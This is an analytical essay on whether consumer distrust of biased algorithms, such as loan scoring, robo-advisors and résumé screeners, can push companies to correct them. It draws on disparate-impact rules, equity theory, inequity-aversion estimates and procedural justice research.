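# Can Consumer Distrust of Unfair Algorithms Make the Market Correct Them?

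## The claim that distrust will correct unfair AI, and the steps it needs

Companies use AI systems to recommend investments, rank job applicants and decide who gets a loan. These systems usually learn from records of past decisions, and they can serve one group of people better than another even when nobody planned it. Lawmakers have tried to address this with anti-discrimination rules. Some people argue that the market will correct much of this unfairness without such rules, because customers dislike unfair systems and take their business elsewhere, and companies fix what drives customers away. Under this pressure, usually called market discipline, a company changes its conduct because it loses, or expects to lose, customers and revenue.

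In its strongest form, the claim is that users lose trust in an unfair system and the developer loses customers as a result. Even a developer who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to find the disparity and repair it. Much of the claim's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone at the company to care about fairness or any regulator to understand the software.

Chilson and Rinehart make the general case in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, their reply to a US agency that asked in 2023 how to make AI accountable. They argue that markets are already "the primary source of accountability" for software. A company that disappoints its customers loses them to rivals, and its bad reputation puts off people who never tried the product. Companies that want buyers to believe them voluntarily pay for audits and certifications. They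 grant that this can fail when buyers cannot judge what they are buying, or when the harm falls on someone else, but add that such failures are often temporary because an entrepreneur can make money by supplying what is missing.

New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, apply the same reasoning to bias. A bank, they say, wants unbiased loan software because it loses money whenever it lends to someone who won't repay or turns away someone who would. Distrust plays no part in this example, since the bank loses the good loan even if no customer ever hears about the bias. This separate incentive is narrower because it covers only disparities that are also expensive errors. The more ambitious claim about distrust is that customers will punish a disparity even when the company would otherwise lose nothing by it.

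*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025), by contrast, calls it unrealistic to expect a profit-maximising firm to consider fairness voluntarily when it sets prices, and turns to taxes to make unfair conduct expensive. Both this view and the claim that distrust will correct unfair AI assume that companies pursue profit. They differ on whether, without intervention, an unfair company would lose enough business to matter.

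### Why the favoured users matter

People who get worse outcomes from a biased system have an obvious reason to leave it. It is less clear whether advantaged users, meaning those whose group gets the better outcomes, would leave too. They may well be the larger group, because a system tends to work best for the people who make up most of its training data (New and Castro mention face recognition trained mostly on pictures of white men), and those people are often the existing customers. They may also be the more profitable group, if better outcomes go to people with more money. Neither is true of every product, but where one is, the reaction of disadvantaged users alone may be a weak signal.

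Suppose a service has 800 male customers and 200 female ones, and it favours the men. If one woman in ten leaves in protest, the company loses 20 customers, or 2% of the total, and might not notice. If one customer in ten leaves regardless of sex, it loses 100, and the difference in lost revenue is even greater if the men hold bigger accounts. Distrust would therefore put more pressure on the company if it also drove away the customers the service favours. In an experiment on a fictional robo-advisor (an app that gives automated financial advice), reported in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021) found no clear difference between the trust lost by the men it favoured and by the women it did not.

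### What counts as a disparity

A system has a disparate impact when its outcomes are markedly worse for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if a lender approves 60 of 100 men who apply and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

US employment practice has a benchmark for this ratio, the four-fifths rule. It comes from 1978 guidelines that were still in the 2024 edition of the federal code (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the employment-law term for disparate impact. If the lender were an employer, it would fall short, because it would have needed to approve 48 women to reach 80%.

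The rule is rough, and the guidelines allow for that. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women are approved, the ratio is 0.67, but approving one more woman would raise it to 0.83, so agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, approval rates of 60% for men and 50% for women pass at 0.83, but agencies may still count the gap because it is plainly not due to chance. The result also depends on whether approvals or rejections are compared. A lender that approves 98% of men and 90% of women passes at 0.92, even though it rejects women five times as often as men.

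Failing the ratio is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that a system is unfair. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a test that produces a gap by showing that it is valid for the job.

National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that American lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment, and that proving it requires proving intent. A lender commits it by marking women down on purpose. But if a lender trains its software on old loan files written by officers who marked women down, the software may produce the same 60 and 42 without the lender intending it.

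The distinction has become more important in the United States because federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact and limiting themselves to intentional discrimination. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the adverse-impact rules could apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution by pushing employers towards racial discrimination. That opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive it. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*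 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Federal lending rules have moved the same way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* records that the bureau issued a rule in April 2026 stating that the main federal law on fair credit does not recognise disparate-impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which criticises the rule, says it took effect on July 21, 2026. The ratio is still a valid calculation whatever its legal standing. But as federal agencies do less about a ratio of 0.70, more depends on whether customers will act.

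### Who uses, who pays and who lives with the decision

The word "consumer" is ambiguous because the person who operates a system, the person who pays for it and the person it makes decisions about (the decision subject) can be one individual or three.

| System | User | Paying customer | Decision subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor in a banking app | Account holder | Account holder | Account holder |
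| Loan-scoring software | Bank's loan staff | Bank | Loan applicant |
| Résumé screener | Recruiter | Employer | Job applicant |
| Parole risk score | Parole officials | Government | Prisoner |

The market claim is most likely to hold in the first row, since the person who suffers from the bias can stop paying. In the second, applicants can go to another bank, but the software developer is unaffected until the bank itself complains or cancels. Any pressure on the developer therefore depends on the bank, which may or may not care.

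Job applicants are even further from being customers, and a rejected applicant has no subscription to cancel. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. Prisoners can't shop around at all. New and Castro, who favour light regulation, give parole as an example of a case where the incentive to correct bias may vanish, because a biased score hurts the person who stays in prison and does little harm to the court system. Chilson and Rinehart concede that users who don't feel an effect on third parties may never pass it on to the company, a problem economists call an externality.

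### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when a product gets worse. *Effective Voice* (2020), a paper on online communities, quotes his definitions. Exit is when customers "stop buying the firm's products" or members leave an organisation. Voice is when they express their dissatisfaction to management or some other authority. People can do both, but loyal customers tend to put off leaving and complain instead.

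Exit and voice give a company different information about a biased system. If a woman closes her account without explanation, the lender can't tell whether she left because of bias, moved house or found a better rate. If she complains that her husband got a larger loan on the same income, the lender knows what to look for, though a single complaint costs it almost nothing. Voice also works for some people who have no exit, such as a job applicant who writes to a newspaper or regulator. The market claim relies mainly on exit, or on voice backed by a believable threat of exit.

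### Distrust is not yet departure

Going from "people find this unfair" to "people will stop using it" involves four different things, which are easy to confuse but which researchers measure in different ways.

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement of how a system treats people. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of it, nearly all from Western democracies, and distinguished it from the formal measures that computer scientists use. There are more than 20 of these measures, and they often contradict one another, so a system can pass one and fail another. People's perceptions need not match any of them.

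Trust is the belief that the system will give correct or useful results. A man might think the lender in the example treats women unfairly and still trust it to judge his own application well. Stated willingness to use is an answer to a survey question, and it doesn't commit the respondent to anything. Actual use is whether and how much people go on to use the system. Companies often track it as retention, which is the share of users who keep using a system or how long they keep using it. Of the four, actual use affects revenue most directly.

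One of the four steps can happen without the others. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) studied financially stressed people in India who borrowed through instant-loan platforms. Algorithmic discrimination did not deter them from borrowing. Some responded to harmful apps by blaming themselves, and shame made new internet users unlikely to tell others about bad experiences. These borrowers urgently needed cash, though, and someone choosing calmly between two investment apps might behave differently.

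### The steps

With these terms in place, the claim breaks down into six steps. In the lender's case they look like this.

1. People notice the disparity. Each applicant sees one decision, her own. The 0.70 appears only when somebody puts everyone's results side by side.
2. They judge it unfair. Some will, but others may suppose that the men had higher incomes or better credit histories, and sometimes they will be right.
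3. They blame the company. They could instead blame the historical data, the outside firm that built the model, or society at large.
4. They leave. This takes somewhere to go, and a reason to think that the other lender is any better.
5. The loss exceeds the cost of repair. The cost includes engineers' time, and also any profit that the company was making from the disparity.
6. The company repairs the disparity itself, and not just its image. Approving more qualified women might win customers back. So might an advertising campaign, or a decision to stop publishing the figures.

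Fewer customers remain after each of the first four steps. If 1,000 customers deal with the lender and half get past each step, then 500 notice, 250 object, 125 blame the lender and about 62 leave. The halves are invented, and the real shares could be far higher or lower, but even fairly generous ones leave a much smaller number at the end than at the start. The last two steps are decisions by the company, which may not fix the problem even if many customers leave, because the repair is expensive or a cheaper gesture works as well.

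A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that the steps don't all have to happen in public. One journalist or auditor can notice the unfairness on everyone's behalf, and a company can act on the prospect of losing customers. But a manager who repairs a system out of fear has to believe that customers would find out, object, hold the company responsible and leave, and that belief is justified only as far as the evidence shows that customers behave this way.

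## What equity theory says about people who gain from unfairness

Equity theory is the main psychological reason to expect that people who gain from an unfair system will mind. According to the theory, people are distressed when what they get out of an exchange, relative to what they put in, is higher or lower than what someone else gets for their share. J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, developed it to explain why workers judge their pay partly by what their colleagues get. Most of the evidence is therefore about workers, so applying it to customers takes some care.

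### The comparison

Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, calls a person's contributions inputs and the rewards outcomes. A worker's inputs include effort, education and experience. Outcomes include pay and status, and also small privileges such as a walnut desk instead of a metal one. The comparison person is usually a co-worker, but it can be a whole group, or the same worker in an earlier job. In a 1965 chapter Adams wrote the condition for equity as two equal ratios:

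own outcomes / own inputs = the other person's outcomes / the other person's inputs

If the left side is larger, the person enjoys an advantageous inequity, which means getting more than a fair share compared with someone else.

Suppose a robo-advisor charges Peter and Maria $100 a year each. They have invested the same amount and want the same things from it, but it earns $600 for Peter and $400 for Maria. Peter's ratio of earnings to fees is 6 and Maria's is 4, so under equity theory both should feel some inequity if they know each other's figures. If Peter had paid $150, his ratio would also be 4, and neither should feel any inequity.

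All of this depends on what people perceive. Something counts as an input only if the person who has it thinks it deserves a return. Adams retells an observation about bank clerks in Paris, some born in the city and some in the provinces, who did identical work for identical wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra money, while the bank's managers thought it didn't. Adams's list of possible inputs includes sex and ethnic background, so a man who believes that men are better investors may feel no inequity when a system favours men, because he thinks he deserves the advantage.

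Adams also graded inequity on a rough scale from 0 to 2. Peter and Maria's case would score 1, because they put in the same but get different amounts. If a lender gave a careless borrower a better rate than a careful one, that would score 2, because the person who gets more has also put in less. A larger inequity causes more discomfort and a stronger urge to get rid of it.

Adams thought that people who are ahead probably need a bigger gap before they feel any inequity, since they can put some of it down to "good fortune". He admitted that he had no direct, reliable evidence for this, but he cited Elliott Jaques's observations of British workers. Workers who earned 10% less than the equitable level complained or wanted to, and if nobody put it right they wanted to change jobs. Those who earned 10 to 15% more than that level had a strong sense of preferential treatment, which could harden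 into bravado "with underlying feelings of unease". The overpaid workers therefore weren't indifferent, but in Adams's account only the underpaid wanted to leave.

### Ways of removing the discomfort

Adams lists eight ways to reduce inequity. Two of them, putting in less and getting more, help only people who are behind. The table shows how the other six apply to Peter, with separate rows for actually changing Maria's side of the comparison and for changing how Peter thinks about it.

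| Way of reducing the inequity | What Peter could do | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Put in more | Move more of his savings to the app | None, and it gains business |
| Take less | Hand back part of his return | Almost none |
| Change Maria's side in practice | Complain until the company improves her returns | Some, if enough customers do it |
| Leave | Close his account | Lost revenue |
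| Revalue his own side | Decide that he took more risk | None |
| Revalue Maria's side | Decide that she gave the app poor information | None |
| Change the comparison person | Compare himself with a colleague who made $700 | None |

Only complaining and leaving create real pressure, and Adams considered leaving a rather radical step. Whether people leave depends on how large the inequity is and how well they tolerate it. He cites a study in which men who said their pay should be higher were absent from work more often, but those men felt underpaid rather than overpaid. Adams thought people could in theory hand money back but were unlikely to do so in practice, though he suspected that unease about inequity explained some of rich people's charitable giving.

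An overpaid worker who feels uneasy can repay the employer by working harder, as early experiments found. The same response would be strange for a favoured customer, who would be giving the company more business and making the biased product more profitable.

The mental ways of resolving inequity are much easier. Adams says that how easily people can switch to comparing themselves with someone else depends partly on how often they encounter the current person. A draftsman sees the colleague at the next drawing board all day, but Peter never sees Maria's account and would have to make an effort to keep comparing himself with her. Adams also mentions forcing the other person to leave. Peter doesn't need to do this, because if women leave the app over its poor returns, he will have fewer of them to compare himself with.

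Adams thought there were limits to what people can talk themselves into. People can't easily forget that they have a degree or what their salary is, though they can more easily change their minds about how much a degree from a particular college is worth. He guessed that people weigh the facts so as to make a small inequity look smaller, but that beyond some point they do the opposite and dwell on it, which strengthens their motive to act. If that is right, Peter might be able to explain away a gap of $200 but not one of $2,000. Adams gave no figure for where the change happens.

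Two workplace studies that Adams reinterpreted show who tends to act on unfairness. At a utility company, ledger clerks had more seniority and more responsible work than the cash posters in the same room, but earned the same weekly pay. The ledger clerks thought they should get a few dollars more, and some of them complained to their union representative. Adams reports no complaint from the cash posters, who were doing well for what they put in.

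In one supermarket chain, a 21-year-old male college student might have to bag groceries for a 17-year-old girl who had the better job of cashier. Both cashiers and baggers told the researcher that such pairings were out of line, so the people who benefited did notice the unfairness. But it was mainly the baggers who responded, by slowing down. Of two stores the researcher compared closely, the one with more of these mismatches needed 3.85 hours of labour per $100 of sales, 27% more than the other's 3.04. This gives some support to the idea that unfairness costs a business money, though the cost seems to have come mostly from the disadvantaged workers.

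### Real equity and equity in the mind

In 1973 Elaine Walster, Ellen Berscheid and William Walster turned equity theory into a general theory of social behaviour. They assume that people are selfish and try to maximise their outcomes, meaning rewards minus costs. If everyone did this without restraint, a group would be in constant conflict, so groups work out compromises, rewarding members who treat others equitably and punishing those who don't. Someone like Peter therefore wants the extra $200 but has also learned to feel uncomfortable about getting it.

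Walster and her co-authors distinguish between restoring actual equity and restoring psychological equity. People can restore actual equity by changing what someone gives or gets, for example by compensating the person who lost out or giving up part of their own gain. They can restore psychological equity by changing only how they see the situation. TheoryHub's *Equity Theory*, a review hosted by Newcastle University, lists several ways to do this, such as playing down the other person's contribution, denying responsibility and justifying the difference.

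Whether people remedy a harm or excuse it depends partly on cost. If people maximise rewards minus costs, a free excuse is more attractive than a $200 remedy. The choice also depends on whether the available remedy fits the harm. In an experiment by Berscheid and Walster, participants who had deprived a woman of something in one game could award her a bonus in a second. They were more likely to do so when the bonus would just cover her loss than when it was too small or too large. The researchers inferred that a victim who exaggerates the harm may end up with less, because the person responsible concludes that no available compensation would be enough.

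Peter can do little to restore actual equity. He has no bonus to award, and if he closes his account Maria still gets $400, so leaving would hardly compensate her. He also has a better excuse than the participants in that experiment, because they had done the harm themselves, while he only used software the company built. Denying responsibility often takes some self-deception, but Peter's denial would be roughly true.

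A joint demand that the company recalculate everyone's returns would fit better, since it could help Maria without Peter having to leave. So under this part of the theory, favoured customers have more reason to complain than to leave, if they act at all. But they may already have decided that their treatment is fair. Adams observed that once an overpaid person believes he isn't overpaid, others will find it extremely difficult to persuade him that he should work harder.

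### The overpayment experiments

The classic evidence that people mind gaining from unfairness comes from experiments on overpaid workers. Adams and William Rosenbaum hired 22 male students to interview members of the public. The students believed the job was real and would last several months, and all of them earned $3.50 an hour. The experimenters told 11 students that they lacked the training and experience to earn that much, and told the other 11 that they were fully qualified and better educated than census takers. Over two and a half hours, the students who felt overpaid completed 0.269 interviews a minute, 42% more than the 0.190 completed by the others.

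Fear of losing their jobs can't fully explain why the overpaid students produced more. Arrowood (1961) tested this explanation by having some participants post their completed interviews to New York, so that they thought the experimenter would never see them. Those who felt overpaid still produced more, averaging 52.4 against 41.5 for those who felt fairly paid. When participants handed their work to the experimenter, the averages were 67.2 for those who felt overpaid and 59.3 for those who felt fairly paid.

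Adams also cites a study of children who pushed a plunger to get M&Ms. During training they got between one and six sweets, depending on how hard they pushed. Then the researcher gave them 25 on each of five trials, however hard they pushed, and a significant number of children pushed harder. Adams took this as an attempt to earn the extra sweets. That interpretation is not very convincing, since a child who has just received 25 M&Ms might push harder in the hope of getting even more.

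Another experiment comes closer to a customer's choice because participants could turn money down. Adams and Rosenbaum paid some participants by the hour and others 30 cents per interview, with nine people in each of four groups. Overpaid hourly workers again did more interviews than fairly paid ones. Overpaid pieceworkers did fewer than fairly paid ones, 0.149 a minute against 0.196, so they earned about $2.69 an hour instead of $3.53. Adams's first explanation was that every extra interview added to the unfairness, so they held back. A customer's decision to use an unfair service less would be a similar response.

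However, a follow-up with 28 pieceworkers made this interpretation less certain. Adams also measured quality this time, by counting the words participants wrote down from each respondent's answers. The overpaid group completed about a third fewer interviews but recorded 69.7 words per interview, against 45.3 for the others. At least part of the drop in quantity came from taking extra care. Adams accepted that this might also explain the earlier result, though he didn't rule out that people were also avoiding further unfairness. Either way, the strongest finding in these experiments is that people who feel overpaid try to give the payer better value.

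A more damaging objection is about self-esteem. The experimenters made people feel overpaid by telling them that they were unqualified. The psychologist Edward Lawler argued in a 1968 review that people who hear this may work hard to prove it wrong, whatever they think about fairness. Arrowood's envelopes don't rule this out, because people who work unseen still know how well they are doing. The objection matters for Peter as well, since nobody has told him that he is a bad investor.

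In a field experiment published in 1988, Jerald Greenberg gave people an advantage without the insult. During an office refurbishment at an insurance company, he randomly assigned 198 underwriting employees to the offices of colleagues with higher, lower or equal status. Compared with people in equal-status offices, those in higher-status offices raised their performance and those in lower-status offices reduced theirs. The larger the mismatch in status, the larger the change. This is much better evidence than the student interviews because the experiment involved more people, and they were doing their real jobs. Some may still have worked harder because a grand office made them feel important. Once again, the people who gained responded by doing more for the organisation that had favoured them.

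### How much people mind being ahead

Studies of distress and satisfaction support equity theory less well than studies of effort do. Lumen Learning's *Process-Based Theories*, a management textbook chapter, concludes that research does not support the original claim that over-rewarded people feel guilty and work harder. Given Greenberg's results, this conclusion is too sweeping about effort, though it is more plausible about guilt. TheoryHub describes a 2018 study of close relationships by Sprecher, in which people who got less than their share were distressed and dissatisfied but people who got more were not. In a 2019 study by Hall and Knox, people with more power than their partner were generally more satisfied with the relationship and trusted the partner more.

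Business relationships may be a better guide to how customers behave than romantic ones. Scheer, Kumar and Steenkamp (2003) compared how Dutch and American car dealers reacted to inequity. According to TheoryHub, the Dutch dealers reacted badly to getting either more or less than their fair share, while the Americans objected only to getting less. Another comparison found that Japanese workers regarded overpayment as unfair, but Chinese and South Korean workers did not. People within a country also differ, and some researchers sort them into "benevolents", who tolerate getting less than others, "equity sensitives", who want their ratio of rewards to contributions to match other people's, and "entitleds", who prefer to get more. A company whose customers were mostly entitleds would face little objection from the ones it favoured.

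In 1989, George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine disputes with another person and rate how satisfied they would be with different divisions of money. People generally disliked being behind much more than being ahead. Their dislike of being ahead depended on the relationship, and it weakened or vanished when they were on bad terms with the other person. Users of an app mostly don't know one another, so Peter probably has neither a grudge against Maria nor any special sympathy for her.

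In experiments published in 2006, Kees van den Bos and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with an unfair advantage when they were less able to think about it. They argue that people first feel pleased at doing well, and need some mental effort to adjust that reaction for unfairness. If so, a study participant who has just read a description of a biased system is more likely to object than a customer who checks an investment balance on the train.

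### Putting numbers on it

Economists have tried to measure both dislikes with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It is the most cited model of how people care about others' payoffs, according to Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*. For two people it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where U is a person's satisfaction, x is that person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The parameter α (alpha) is how much satisfaction the person loses for each dollar of being behind, and β (beta) is the loss for each dollar of being ahead. Only one of the two can apply at a time. Someone with α and β both at zero cares only about their own money.

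Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of these parameters from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β was 0.331, with a range of 0.266 to 0.396. The values Fehr and Schmidt originally chose to match earlier bargaining experiments average 0.85 for α and about 0.32 for β. The estimated dislike of being behind has therefore fallen by nearly half, while the estimated dislike of being ahead has barely changed.

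With the new averages, Peter values his $600 at 600 − 0.331 × 200, or about $534. Maria values her $400 at 400 − 0.467 × 200, or about $307. The gap lowers the value of Peter's money to him by about $66 and Maria's to her by about $93.

In *Distribution*, Collins rearranges the formula so that a person who is ahead gives a weight of β to the other person's payoff and 1 − β to their own. Peter thus puts about a third of the weight on Maria's money and two-thirds on his own. If he gave her a dollar, he would lose 67 cents' worth of satisfaction and gain back 33, so he wouldn't volunteer to do it. He would need a β above 0.5 to want to share equally. He would need a β above 1 to want to destroy his own money just to reduce his lead, and Fehr and Schmidt ruled that out as implausible. Whether he would leave the app depends on the alternatives as well as on β.

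The data are too messy to conclude from these averages that being behind hurts about 40% more than being ahead. The two ranges overlap, and α is larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates that cover both parameters. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for the possibility that researchers publish some results more readily than others, the order reversed, with α at 0.340 and β at 0.400. They found no compelling evidence of such publication bias, so the unadjusted figures remain their main result. Still, estimates from this formula don't strongly support the claim that people always mind disadvantage more than advantage.

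The raw average of β depends on the task. It is 0.31 when participants choose between divisions of money and 0.11 in games where the other player's actions also affect the result. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when they alone caused it and the other person could do nothing. Peter didn't choose the division between himself and Maria, so his discomfort may be closer to the lower average, although he isn't playing a game against her either. About one in seven estimates of β is zero or negative, which means the participants didn't mind being ahead or even liked it.

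The formula also leaves out inputs. In a typical dictator game, one participant divides money supplied by the experimenter, and neither has done much to earn it, so it is hard to claim that one deserves more. Bank customers can point to a good credit history or years of careful saving. They have the excuses that Adams described, so β estimates from dictator games may overstate how uncomfortable they would be with an unfair advantage.

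### What to expect from a favoured customer

If Peter learns about Maria's returns and accepts that they both put in the same, equity theory predicts that he will feel some unease. It will usually be weaker than Maria's, though the reason to expect this comes more from the studies of pay and relationships than from the estimates of α and β. Even with the adjusted estimates, under which each dollar of the gap bothers Peter more than it bothers Maria, his $600 is worth $520 to him, so he would prefer it to a fair system that paid them both $400. He can also get rid of the unease without giving anything up, by deciding that he took more risk or by comparing himself with somebody else. This would be harder if the gap were very large or if he knew and liked the person he was comparing himself with.

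In the robo-advisor experiment by Draws and colleagues, men and women lost similar amounts of trust, which fits this prediction poorly. If people judged the system only by comparing ratios, the favoured men should have kept more of their trust. This doesn't refute the theory, because distress and trust are different. But the men may have been reacting to something other than their own share, such as what they inferred from the bias about how the system makes its decisions. Adams's ratios don't include that, only what people put in and what they get out.

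## What procedural justice research says about people who get good outcomes

In the robo-advisor experiment, the favoured men may have objected to how the system produced its advice rather than to what they got out of it. Psychologists call the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision procedural justice, and have studied it in courtrooms and workplaces since the 1970s. The market claim needs people to object to a bad process even when they do well out of it, but most of the classic research suggests that people who do well care least about the process.

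### What makes a process fair

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, shaped this line of research with a 1975 book on legal disputes. They distinguished process control, how far people can present evidence on their own behalf before a decision, from decision control, whether they have any say in the decision itself. Defendants, for example, can tell their side of the story but have no vote on the verdict. Thibaut and Walker argued that people value process control because they expect it to get them better results. An online loan applicant has little of either kind of control, because she just enters her income and employment history and software makes the decision.

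Gerald Leventhal and two colleagues proposed a longer list in 1980. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises their view that people judge a procedure fair if it follows six rules. The table applies these rules to the lender that trained its software on biased officers' files and approves 60 of 100 men but only 42 of 100 women. It assumes the women would have repaid as reliably as the men and that rejected applicants can appeal.

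| Leventhal's rule | What the lender does | Does the disparity break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Be consistent | Scores everyone with the same formula | No |
| Keep self-interest out | Gives no employee a reward for rejecting women | No |
| Use accurate information | Relies on files that understate women's reliability | Yes |
| Allow correction | Reviews a rejection if the applicant appeals | No |
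| Represent everyone concerned | Never compares results for men and women | Probably |
| Meet moral standards | Turns away women who would have repaid | Yes, for most people |

Some of these answers are debatable. Researchers often call the rule about self-interest "bias suppression", and if that bias includes the old officers' prejudice, the lender breaks this rule too. The answer on accuracy depends on the assumption about repayment. If the women were worse risks, the lender could have the same 60 and 42 even with perfectly accurate information.

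Still, the lender can honestly advertise that it treats every application alike and lets people appeal. Applicants can see both for themselves. But to find out that the old files were wrong about women, someone would have to compare many applicants' scores with how they later repaid.

In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different reason why people care about process. According to their group-value theory, people get part of their identity and self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and they take fair treatment as a sign that the group respects them. A fair hearing therefore matters to them even if it doesn't change the result.

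### Process matters most when the outcome is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples of people such as employees, litigants and students. The studies covered both how fair a process was and how good its outcome was for the person judging it. Usually, an unfair process made people react much worse when their outcome was bad, but made less difference when it was good.

These invented ratings of trust in a lender, from 0 to 10, have the same pattern:

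| | Fair process | Unfair process | Trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Bad outcome | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the lender has 800 favoured customers and 200 disadvantaged ones, and all of them learn that the process is unfair. If they react as in the table, average trust falls by 1.6 points, compared with 4 if the favoured customers minded as much as the others. So if the usual interaction applies to biased AI, the favoured customers, whose reaction the company would notice most, would react less than the disadvantaged ones.

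In a 1978 experiment by Stephen LaTour, 99 male students played company presidents on trial. Some chose their own lawyer, while others had to accept a single court-appointed lawyer who represented both sides. On one nine-point rating, students who won under the single-lawyer procedure averaged 8.83, and those who lost under it averaged 1.45. The winners had almost no room to give a higher rating under a fairer procedure, so the limit of the scale could explain why the procedure affected their ratings less than the losers'. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that the same pattern appeared on another rating, where winners averaged only 5.25.

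The interaction also appears in measures closer to exit. Magner surveyed 220 American accounting professors about their performance appraisals. Having a say in the appraisal was more strongly related to trust in the head of department and to wanting to stay at the university among professors with bad appraisals than among those with good ones.

Robert Folger, who worked on several of the early experiments, thought people become resentful when they can easily imagine a better outcome and an unfair procedure is the reason they didn't get it. His explanation fits Peter, the investor who earned $600 while Maria earned $400. Maria can easily imagine earning $600, but Peter's obvious alternative is her $400, so he has no lost money to resent even though the process is unfair.

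It also matters whether people learn about the outcome or the procedure first. In four of the studies that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed, Kees van den Bos and colleagues asked Dutch students to imagine applying for a job, or had them take a test, and varied both the result and the accuracy of the assessment. When students heard about the procedure first, its accuracy mattered a lot to those who failed and somewhat to those who succeeded. When they heard the result first, accuracy made no difference to those who succeeded. Customers usually learn the result first. Peter sees his balance every month, but might not read about the algorithm until years later, if at all.

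Peter even has a reason not to want to know that the app favours men. In studies by Schroth and Shah, a good result raised people's self-esteem more when they thought the procedure was fair, perhaps because they could take credit for the result. If Peter accepts that the app favours men, he also has to accept that he may be a less clever investor than he thought.

### How far the review applies to biased AI

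In their 1996 review, Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't combine the results into one estimate, because the studies measured things as different as job commitment and theft. Their review therefore shows that the interaction is common, but not how large it is. A few studies found no interaction, or the reverse of it.

A bigger problem is that this research treats a fair outcome and a profitable one as roughly the same thing. This is reasonable for most of the studies, since people tend to think they deserve what they get. But the two differ for a favoured customer, who profits because the outcome is unfair.

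Many of the experiments also used procedures that were unfair to the participant. Lind and Lissak, for example, had students play defendants in a trial where the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. Those who won were especially satisfied, probably because they felt they had won in spite of the judge. Peter can't feel this about an app that was biased in his favor.

The closest match is a 1987 experiment by Jerald Greenberg. He paid students more or less than another participant, and based the difference either on performance or on something arbitrary. As in other studies, the arbitrary rule had less effect on those who gained from it, both on how fair they thought their pay was and on whether they intended to report the experimenter to an ethics board. This is decent evidence that people complain less about an unfair process that has paid them well, though the participants were students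 and the sums were small.

Like equity theory, the process-outcome interaction therefore predicts that favoured users will lose less trust than disadvantaged ones. This prediction fits the robo-advisor experiment poorly, so the favoured men may have had another reason to object.

### Reasons to object while gaining

Group-value theory suggests a reason why people who get good outcomes might still object to an unfair procedure. If people get part of their identity from a group, an unfair procedure can make them question the group's values and then their own. A credit union member who helped elect its board might be ashamed to learn that the credit union shortchanges women, even if his own loan was cheap. This motive should be strong where customers feel they belong, as in a cooperative or a professional association. It is probably weak for a banking app that someone chose for its free first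 month.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld's reading of the theory also weakens the market claim. They argue that when people find a group's procedures unfair, they may start to treat the relationship as businesslike and pay more attention to what they get from it. That gives Maria another reason to leave, but it gives Peter a reason to stay, because he gets $600.

Self-interest could also lead a favoured customer to object, if he fears that the same process will disadvantage him later. People tend to regard procedures as fairly permanent, so they use them to predict how an organisation will treat them. Peter has reason to worry if the system is erratic, because it might not favour him next year. If it reliably favours men, he has good grounds to expect that he will keep benefiting. He might still worry about how he will be treated after 60, reasoning that a company that never checked its results for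 women probably never checked them for older people either.

Van den Bos and Miedema (2000) argue in *Toward understanding why fairness matters* that fairness matters most to people who feel unsure about something they care about. In three experiments reported in *Uncertainty management*, the fairness of a procedure had a stronger effect on how participants felt about their treatment if they had first answered two questions about what it is like to feel uncertain. In *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments*, Van den Bos and Lind (2002) developed this idea into a general model in which people find uncertainty threatening and use fairness to cope with it.

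Customers often lack the information to judge an outcome directly. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, considered people in this position, who know their own result but not anyone else's. Peter can't easily tell whether his $600 came from good advice or a lucky year, so news that the process is biased might make him doubt the advice and lose trust, even if he feels no sympathy for Maria.

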